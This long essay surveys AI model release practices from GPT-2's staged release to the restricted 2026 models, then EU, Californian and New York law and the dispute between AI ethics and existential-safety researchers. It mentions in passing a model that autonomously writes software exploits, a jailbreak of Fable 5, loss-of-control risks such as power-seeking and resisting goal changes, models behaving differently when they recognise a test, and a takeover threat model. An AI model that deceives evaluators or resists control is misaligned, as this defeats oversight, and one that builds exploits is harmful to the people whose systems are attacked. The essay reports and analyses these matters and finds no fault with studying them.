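According to Howard, academics who worked on language processing mostly reacted badly. They argued that GPT-2 was only a larger version of a model OpenAI had already published, and that the secrecy served to attract attention. Howard thought the first point missed why the public was amazed. In his view, the hardest step in technology is often showing that something is possible, which OpenAI had done.

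Howard's main concern was who could use the technology. He estimated that another organisation could train a similar model in a month for about $50,000 in rented computing power, or perhaps $100,000 with some trial and error. A government that wanted to influence an election could easily afford that, but a small university or charity might not. Withholding the model would therefore do little to stop the most dangerous users and would deprive many defenders of a tool they needed. But a sudden release would resemble a "zero-day" attack, which exploits a software flaw before anyone has had time to prepare, and Howard remained undecided.

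The comparison with software flaws was also limited because a manufacturer can use the delay to fix the flaw, while nobody could fix the public's willingness to believe fluent text. OpenAI's delay gave people time to build detectors and discuss the problem, but there was no clear point at which they would be ready.

Other researchers thought that releasing a generator would help defend against misuse. Rowan Zellers and colleagues built a fake-news generator called GROVER and found that it was very good at recognising its own output. They argued for making such generators public. OpenAI replied that publication would also help attackers, and that no detector was reliable enough to prevent this. OpenAI's best detector was based on a different kind of model that doesn't write text, which weakened the case for releasing the generator as a defence.

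The critics were right that others could reproduce GPT-2. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so, and Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters. Later that month two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the largest GPT-2. OpenAI still waited until November to release its own, saying it wanted to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

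OpenAI had announced GPT-2 without knowing how soon its competitors would have something similar. Once it could no longer keep the technology from anyone, its remaining argument was that it was setting a precedent, because labs would one day build something more dangerous and should practise beforehand. In its report, OpenAI recommended better ways to weigh the risks of publication, better arrangements for outside researchers to study unreleased models, and more communication between labs. It also offered a template agreement for sharing models, but concluded from its own negotiations that no standard approach would work for everyone.

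The precedent influenced some developers in 2019. Hugging Face decided not to release its large conversational model, and GROVER's creators at first withheld the larger versions. AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator that matched the size of models already available. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he would release his own copy of GPT-2 and then changed his mind, arguing that the field needed norms of caution before someone built a truly dangerous model.

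The habit did not last. According to The Decoder, labs turned to testing models and adding safeguards before selling access to them. Companies still kept most of their leading models' weights secret, which by then also protected a valuable product. Weights are the trained parameters that let someone run and modify a model independently. Chip Huyen, an engineer then at Nvidia, had said in 2019 that staged release was of little use for something so easy to copy, but might set a precedent for future projects.

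### Open models with conditions

AI ethics researchers tended to ask how a release would affect people and who would be left without access. They generally trusted disclosure and conditions on release more than a lab's private judgement.

In 2018 a group led by the computer scientist Brent Hecht proposed that peer reviewers make authors discuss the harm their work might do. NeurIPS, the conference where the fairness workshop began, required papers submitted in 2020 to include a broader impact statement covering ethical issues and possible consequences for society. Existential-safety researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute, later helped write a guide to composing the statements, though the idea came mainly from outside their field.

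Researchers write an impact statement before deciding on access, so it can reveal problems while they can still change their plans. But an author could write a vague paragraph and publish everything anyway. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that covered negative effects among other topics.

The Partnership on AI, whose members include companies and campaign groups, tried to develop norms that both researchers and labs would accept. It held a discussion with OpenAI and others in March 2019 and began a joint project in June. In 2021 it published six recommendations, asking researchers to disclose more about possible harm, managers to review risks early, and conferences to create a separate process for risky papers. The recommendations did not specify which models a lab should withhold.

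BLOOM, a language model released in July 2022, offered an alternative to withholding. Hugging Face coordinated BigScience, the project that built it, and more than 1,000 researchers took part. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2, and worked in 46 human languages. Anyone could download it after accepting a licence that prohibited certain uses, including giving medical advice, predicting whether a person would commit a crime, and publishing generated text without saying that a machine had written it. Anyone who shared the model had to pass on the same restrictions.

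Licences of this kind have a clear link to the ethics community, as Hecht was among the researchers who made the general case for them at FAccT in 2022. They also address the complaint about open science, because a small university gets the same model as a large company. Their weakness is enforcement. A licence may deter a hospital or a police force, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it won't stop an anonymous fraudster.

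Stable Diffusion, an image generator released a month after BLOOM, used a similar licence. Its developer, Stability AI, at first offered the model only through its own service. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Solaiman's survey of release methods, recounts that someone leaked the weights 12 days later. She wrote that serious research into a model's social effects usually takes weeks, months or even years, so an accidental release can end that research before it produces results.

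### The return of withheld models in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, generally available. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write programs to exploit them, without human help. Anthropic offered it to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only.

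Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and says that more than 40 other organisations received access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. It attributed the model's hacking ability to its general skill with software. The same skill can be used to repair a flaw or to attack it, so the danger is hard to separate from the benefit.

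The evidence was much stronger than it had been for GPT-2. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model produced two in several hundred attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos completed 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*.

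Experts still disagreed about how alarming this was. The British tests used weak defences, and Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared beating them to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity, said many of his colleagues had expected roughly this much progress. He added that companies selling security products, and security executives at other organisations, have an incentive to emphasise the worst outcomes.

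Delay has a more definite use with Mythos than it had in 2019. If Mythos finds a flaw in a program, the software's owner can repair it before attackers have a similar model. This is nearly the same as the old disclosure custom, except that it delays the release of the tool that finds flaws as well as the disclosure of the flaws. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepted the restriction for that reason, saying the risks were credible and trusted teams needed extra time.

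In June, Anthropic released two successors. Claude Mythos 5 went to selected partners, and Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, went to the public. On 12 June, days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company could comply only by disabling them for everybody.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials apparently knew of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration had uncovered only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent legal process. According to the Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity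 review* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former Facebook chief security officer, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and also found no risk that other models didn't present.

Anthropic's own warnings had helped attract this attention. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, saying that Amodei had come to Washington and in effect announced he had created a "cyber weapon". A lab that publicises a danger to justify its own caution can also give a government grounds to take over the decision about release.

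The government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 from late June and lifted the restrictions on Fable soon after. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised officials early access to future models. Anthropic also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

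OpenAI limited access to its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 June. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says the government had asked the company to begin with a small group of partners whose names OpenAI had shared with officials. OpenAI objected to making this arrangement permanent because it kept good tools from users and defenders. About 20 partners had access before the general release on 9 July, according to Quartz (2026).

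Google followed at the end of September, giving Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts at first and saying that a model this capable needed a "phased approach" (eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes similar early access for governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. By November Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2, again only to vetted organisations, and was offering the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5.2.

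### Safety, security, cost or competition?

In the table, "security" means protecting computer systems from attack, while "safety" is the broader aim of preventing harm from AI.

| Release | Reason the lab gave | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Deceptive, biased or abusive text | Safety, and a wish to set a precedent |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Attackers could exploit its hacking skills | Security |
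| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, withdrawn June 2026 | A government order that Anthropic opposed | Government power, used on security grounds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | A government request, and uncertainty about its abilities | Government pressure over security |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Hackers could misuse it | Security |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | It could help with cyberattacks or dangerous weapons | Security, and safety in biology |

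Publicity is the main rival explanation for Mythos Preview's restricted release. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus accused Anthropic of playing the media, as he thought OpenAI had done with GPT-2. He objected that the company put a supposedly dangerous model on general sale once it had "tacked some guardrails on". But Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release models of this class once it had better safeguards, so the later sale doesn't show that the original warning was insincere. The warning could have been justified and also good publicity.

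Cost is a weaker explanation. Large models are expensive to run, and a company short of computing power might prefer to present the shortage as caution. That is hard to rule out for Mythos Preview, which cost $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. But Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40, and the company still restricts access. Anthropic sells the same underlying model to everyone as Fable 5.2, so a shortage of computing power can't explain why only vetted organisations get the version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI openly gave limited capacity as the reason only some customers would get a faster version of Sol.

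Competition usually pushes labs towards wider release, because a model earns less when few people can use it. But competition may also have helped restricted access to spread. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI* reports that soon after Glasswing began, OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its leading model for defensive work, and expanded its own programme for trusted users. Such programmes give a lab close relations with banks, governments and large technology companies, which are valuable customers.

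Existential-safety researchers influenced the 2026 restrictions more through people than through formal rules. Clark and Amodei, who both contributed to the 2018 report on malicious use, later helped found Anthropic. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to withhold Mythos Preview, and OpenAI said Sol was below its critical threshold for cyberattacks. The capability thresholds in these frameworks therefore triggered neither restriction.

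Anthropic did take one step that came directly from existential-safety concerns. It delayed wide internal use of an early version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours to check whether the model might damage the company's own systems, the first time it had delayed internal use for such a review.

OpenAI had named bias among its reasons in 2019, but bias was not a stated reason for any of these restrictions. Anthropic put its bias tests for Mythos Preview in an appendix and explained that they mattered less when so few people would use the model.

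### Who chooses the first users

When a lab chooses who may test an unreleased model, the testers have a reason to soften their criticism, because they may lose access if they publish something embarrassing. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford study, therefore proposed that independent auditors examine a model during a staged release, and that a neutral board or federal auditors decide who gets early access. This would have combined OpenAI's delay with the outside audits that ethics researchers had developed. A board could also have included people whom a lab would overlook.

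In 2026 Anthropic and Google selected their own first users. According to Quartz, OpenAI needed approval for Sol from an administration that was also negotiating over a possible stake in the company. A government that is independent of a lab may still favour some beneficiaries over others. When officials first allowed Mythos 5 back into use, they limited it to organisations in the United States, although banks and hospitals in other countries run much of the same software.

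## Which of these practices have become legal duties?

Published documentation and frontier safety frameworks are now partly legal duties in the European Union and California, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legal requirements for bias testing, the original purpose of the model card, are weaker. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring software, but the duty falls on employers rather than the companies that build the software, and very few employers have published an audit.

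### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, in the European market. The Act describes these duties broadly, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a more detailed Code of Practice, which came out on 10 July 2025. The Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signing is voluntary. A company that signs and follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while other companies must prove this by different means.

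The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. They took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but the Commission could not demand information, inspect models or order recalls until a year later.

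Apart from a chapter on copyright, the Code has two parts, which cover different companies.

| | Transparency chapter | Safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | All developers of general-purpose models, with an exemption for many open-source ones | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Main documents | A Model Documentation Form | A safety framework, and a report on each model |
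| Who receives them | Regulators on request; businesses that build on the model get part of the form | The EU's AI Office |
| What the public must get | Contact details | A summary, where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk |

Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), a developer must fill in a form covering the model's intended or prohibited uses, the origin of the training data, how the developer selected and cleaned that data, and the energy and computing power used in training. The developer must keep each version of the form for ten years after the model goes on the market.

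The form has no place for test results, so it can't show which people a model works badly for. Its one item on bias asks developers to describe, in a recommended 200 words, any methods they used to deal with bias in the training data. Only regulators may ask for that description, so a bank that wants to build a loan system on the model has no right to it under the form. Developers need only consider publishing the form, so the public may see none of it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a campaign group that took part in the drafting, objected to this provision in the third draft. The Act separately requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

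The safety and security chapter is much more demanding. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each developer to write a framework that defines levels of risk and the safeguards for each. The Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives the rest of the procedure. The levels must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and they must include at least one that the model hasn't yet reached. If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and may have to restrict, withhold or recall the model. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless the developer can't find any or the model is no riskier than an existing one.

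Developers still choose the levels and decide what risk is acceptable, as they do in their voluntary frameworks. But they now have to justify the decision to a regulator, which receives the unredacted report even if the public version is redacted.

The Act presumes a model belongs in the most advanced group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would cover about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the limit within a few years and asked the Commission to update it.

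### Where the Code's wording came from

Several items in the Code resemble things that labs were already doing.

| Item in the Code | Earlier practice | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Intended and prohibited uses | Model card | Close match, though the chapter never mentions model cards |
| Origin, selection and cleaning of data | Datasheet | Similar questions, but none about crowdworkers' pay |
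| Capability levels that trigger safeguards or a halt | Frontier safety framework | Close match in structure and name |
| Access for vetted users first, then for more people | Staged release | Close match, given as an example of a safeguard |
| Protecting model weights from theft | RAND's security advice, which Google DeepMind had already used | The chapter names RAND's report |

Lawmakers knew about the ethics community's documents. *Recital 89*, part of the AI Act's introductory text, mentions "model cards and data sheets" as widely adopted practices, but it only encourages their use, and only for open-source components other than general-purpose models. The documentation form first appeared in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), whose drafters said they added it so that developers could record everything in one place. Its more immediate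 source is the Act's annexes, which list the information that developers must keep.

### Which risks every developer must assess

The safety chapter requires every developer to assess four "systemic" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Its description of loss of control includes self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changed goals, all established subjects of existential-safety research.

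Discrimination is not one of the four risks. It appears in a longer list that developers must draw on when they look for further risks, and in a list of harmful tendencies a model might have. Even then, a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Much weaker models also discriminate, so a developer could argue that bias doesn't qualify.

Civil-rights groups had fought this during the drafting. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) complained that the drafters had moved privacy to an optional list, although an international report on AI safety treated it as a systemic risk. In a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (CDT, 2025), campaigners also objected to the weaker treatment of fundamental rights and child sexual abuse material. *Human Rights Are Universal,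 Not Optional* (Tech Policy Press) contrasted discrimination, which was "already happening today", with "long-term existential risks", and blamed corporate pressure.

The dispute depended on how to read the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The Act ties such risk to "high-impact capabilities", which supports the narrow reading. The Act's lead negotiators replied in a public letter that systemic risk can also arise just because very many people use a model. The final text is a compromise in which developers must consider discrimination but may conclude that it falls outside the chapter.

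Not all the critics wanted a longer list of risks. Hugging Face argued in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, that the chosen risks would shut out smaller developers and researchers.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes SB 53 as the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from frontier developers, and finds that New York's law now follows it closely.

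| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main target | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each model | Largely the same, with extra duties on incidents and ownership |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
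| Enforcement | Attorney General only | Attorney General, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* explains that large developers must review their frameworks every year and publish any important change within 30 days, with a reason. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a transparency report, which includes the model's intended uses and restrictions on its use. Model cards cover these topics too, but the frameworks and risk assessments concern catastrophe. According to a CalMatters bill digest, a separate California law requires developers who offer generative AI to Californians to post documentation of their training data, which is closer to what a datasheet provides.

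Both states weakened their bills before finishing them. A California Legislature analysis shows that amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Under the amendments, risk assessments of models that a company uses only internally are confidential, and the state's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries. New York's penalties were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

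Hochul's reason, given in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), was that she thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The state has since given a new office the power to make its own rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so that office can add detail.

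### The threat of federal pre-emption

Congress can override state laws, a power called pre-emption. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order does not repeal any state law by itself.

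Two attempts at legislation followed. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. In September, three senators were negotiating a bill that would override state laws, require developers to design products to prevent catastrophe, and let the government block a release. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that nobody had published the text and that the negotiators disagreed about who would run the safety tests. The bill would let developers challenge a blocked release in court, which is close to the legal process Anthropic had asked for when the government forced it to withdraw Fable 5.

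Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the differing state laws to survive the midterm elections, though the new Congress might still agree on a federal standard.

### New York City's bias audits

Ethics research had more influence on laws about discrimination and automated decisions. The clearest case is New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and in force since July 2023. It bars employers from using certain hiring software without a bias audit, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Each year, an independent auditor must compare the software's results by sex, by race and by both together. The employer must publish a summary and notify applicants.

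The main measure is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women:

0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8

Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum, so an employer can comply with it while publishing a very low ratio, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

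Few employers have published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers, and they found audits from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if the software's score outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human decision. Each employer judges for itself whether its use meets that test. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer owed one. The city relies on complaints to enforce the law, but applicants rarely know enough to complain.

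In the published audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. But publishing a low ratio could invite a lawsuit, so employers with bad results had a reason not to publish them. Missing data can also hide a problem. Suppose software advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84, and rejects another 40 people who did not state their sex. If all 40 were women, the true ratio would be 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often turn an apparent pass into a failure in this way.

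The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) ordered a study of how automated decision tools affect employees. Other laws on automated decisions also apply to the companies that build the systems. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts SB 53 with the Colorado AI Act, which covers both the development and the use of "high-risk" systems.

### Do legal duties make a practice last?

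Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own frontier safety framework now faces a penalty, as a second California Legislature analysis confirms. The developer can still rewrite the framework to promise less, though it must publish a reason for important changes. In February 2026, after SB 53 had taken effect, Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause. The law may encourage vaguer promises, since these are harder to break.

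The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum to count as a large developer. The largest labs would notice the bad publicity more than the fine, so the law still depends partly on the norm.

SB 53 should avoid the worst problem with New York City's law, because outsiders can usually tell which companies build frontier models and earn enough to qualify, and would notice if one hadn't published a framework. It is much harder for them to see whether a company follows the framework it publishes. There is still little evidence on compliance, since SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and New York State's law has not yet taken effect. In Europe, much of the evidence goes only to regulators.

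Local Law 144 shows that a practice can remain a legal duty while rarely being carried out. Gerchick and colleagues found that even the audits employers published did not always stay online. Some employers or auditors replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one audit disappeared before the researchers had saved it properly.

### Why the wording can't settle who caused a law

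Local Law 144 requires results for combinations of race and sex, which *Gender Shades* and the model card also included. But its categories come from the federal employment commission, and the 0.8 benchmark that employers aim for also predates both papers. The law grew out of efforts to make the city's own algorithms more transparent, and industry lobbying narrowed the range of tools it covers. Ethics researchers may have persuaded the council that hiring software needed auditing, but the law's text alone isn't enough to show that they did.

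It is hard to tell whether existential-safety researchers directly influenced the legal duties on frontier safety frameworks, because the largest labs already had such frameworks by 2025 and lawmakers could have copied them without consulting any of these researchers. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's third draft with companies' existing practices. This comparison can show how much they overlap, but not why the drafters chose a measure. Law now also influences practice, as in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers that draws mainly on the EU Code, and also on SB 53 and earlier company policies.

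The Code's chairs and vice-chairs are better evidence of the two research communities' influence than its wording. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, chaired one of the groups that wrote the safety chapter. Rishi Bommasani, a founder of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, was vice-chair for the transparency chapter. Both had a direct say in the content, but they worked with other experts, within limits set by the Act, and revised their drafts after comments from companies and campaigners.

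The RAISE Act's amendments are the easiest of these texts to trace. The governor put her objections in writing, legislators agreed to changes, and the new version used California's revenue threshold. This explains why New York's law resembles California's, but it doesn't show who influenced California's law.

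## Where have the two groups clashed, and where have they worked together?

The main dispute between ethics researchers and existential-safety researchers became widely known in spring 2023. Ethics researchers argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, and that this benefits the companies responsible. Existential-safety researchers replied that extinction would be a far greater harm and that people can worry about both. Experiments on the public give little support to the idea that worrying about one makes people worry less about the other, but they can't show how labs or funders divide their money. In academic papers, the two groups mostly ignore each other.

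### The 2023 pause letter

In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. The institute also asked whether anyone should build "nonhuman minds" that might eventually outnumber and replace people, as quoted in New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*. The letter's first footnote cited *Stochastic Parrots*, the paper that preceded Gebru's departure from Google, as evidence that advanced AI could be dangerous.

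Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who had written that paper, objected within days in a reply published through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. They wrote that language about "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do and makes people think there is someone behind the text. They argued that it also hides who is responsible, because harm comes from the people and companies that build and sell the systems. They thought the letter ignored three kinds of harm: exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

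The two sides agreed more on remedies than on the reasons for them. The institute wanted watermarks on synthetic media, outside audits and legal liability for harm. Gebru and her co-authors also supported watermarks, and wanted the law to make companies document and disclose their training data and model designs. But they thought the letter's warnings about imaginary minds overshadowed its good proposals.

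No large lab paused its AI training in response to the open letter of March 2023. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many ethics researchers took the signatures as confirmation that the warnings did the companies no harm.

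### Why ethics researchers call it a distraction

The simplest argument against focusing on rogue superintelligence is that attention is limited. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* warns that this focus could draw regulators, researchers and the public away from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. It adds that work on these present problems would also reduce the danger of a later catastrophe. If that is right, people worried about extinction have reason to work on them too.

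Critics also argue that fear of AI is good for business. Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. The editorial added that this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender similarly said in May of that year that the warnings were part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" that takes attention from environmental damage and the exploitation of labour.

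On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards. Two days later, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reported Gebru's view that executives advertise faulty systems as superintelligent and then lobby to police themselves to avoid liability under existing law. Gebru called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

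Some evidence fits this account. A voluntary standard costs a company much less than a lawsuit, so executives have an obvious reason to prefer it. But alarm has also cost companies money. Anthropic had to disable two models in June 2026 after its own warnings helped attract the government's attention. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas point out in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* that companies can exploit stories about uncontrollable AI whether or not the stories are true. Evidence that a company profits from a warning therefore doesn't show whether the danger is real.

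In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the ideas of seven movements motivate both the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a person can, and much of the worry about it. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements differ, but many of their members expect technology to transform humanity, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future. Gebru and Torres traced the movements' ideas to twentieth-century eugenics.

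The history may explain why certain donors and founders care about AGI, but it provides little evidence about whether AGI would be dangerous. It also describes some people in the field better than others. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) lists the belief that all safety researchers are committed longtermists among the oversimplifications that persist when the two fields don't talk.

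Gebru and Torres also made an engineering argument that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. Engineers test a product against its intended use, so nobody can properly test a system that is meant to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore preferred systems with a defined purpose. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, similarly calls a safe frontier model "an oxymoron", because labs mostly try to make a model's output more reliable, and safety engineers have long known that reliable software can still be unsafe. These are serious criticisms of system cards, which can report tests of only a few of a model's possible uses. They support building narrower products, but companies already sell general ones, and without tests the public would know even less about them.

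In a September 2026 interview with WIRED, part of which Moskovitz (2026) quoted on Mastodon, Gebru objected to the phrase "our models went rogue". "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" she asked. She said that when a bridge collapses, people want to know who built it so badly, not whether it was ethical or sentient.

The comparison works well for liability, because a company that sells a harmful system should answer for it however the harm came about. It works less well for testing. A bridge behaves the same during an inspection, but OpenAI has warned that its models may behave differently when they recognise a test. To hold a company responsible for a model's deception, an investigator still has to find out when and how the model deceives people.

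Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026) reported that a former employee thought time might be running out to prevent that outcome. On the same day, Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts people from data centres and AI weapons while executives get very rich.

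### How existential-safety researchers answer

Existential-safety researchers most often reply that the harm they worry about would be larger. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, said that digital intelligence replacing people was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, though he added that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention. Some argue that a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent, on average, to 80 million deaths, so even a small reduction in the risk would be worth a great deal.

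This calculation is weak because nobody can estimate the 1% from past cases, and a large enough imagined harm can outweigh almost any real one. Critics fear what Roytburg and Miller call "deferred justice", in which people suffering discrimination have to wait until somebody has dealt with a danger that may never come.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, argues that the dispute depends on whether the risk is real. Häggström, a mathematician who says his heart is mostly on the safety side, sets out the case in three claims:

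- People can build a machine far better than any human at the skills needed to take over the world.
- They may do so fairly soon.
- Unless they take great care over its goals, it may pursue aims that conflict with human welfare.

If all three claims are true, research on controlling AI is essential. If they are false, Meredith Whittaker, who helped lead the Maven protest, was right to call extinction a "ghost story", and the money should go elsewhere. Häggström complains that ethics researchers who want less discussion of the risk seldom explain which claim they reject. But someone can accept that the risk exists and still think the next dollar would do more good elsewhere, for instance because nobody yet knows how to reduce the risk.

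Häggström found that demands for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from ethics researchers, while safety researchers rarely objected to ethics work itself. He had expected such demands from both sides. One likely reason for the difference is that existential-safety researchers had generous donors and many allies inside the labs, so they had less to gain from complaining about a rival.

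Roytburg and Miller mention existential-safety researchers' objection that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" in ethics work can be too vague for an engineer to act on. This objection is weak against disaggregated evaluation, which gives engineers specific instructions, but fairer against many published principles.

Another complaint is that companies use ethics to protect their reputations. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner described his resignation as part of a larger story about powerful people who broke their ethical promises. Ethics researchers had made much the same accusation for years, including against Google. Safety researchers have also accused their own field. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found that many AI safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is, so a company can present ordinary technical progress as progress in safety. Both groups therefore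 suspect labs of using research for publicity, though each tends to notice this first in the other's field.

### What the experiments found

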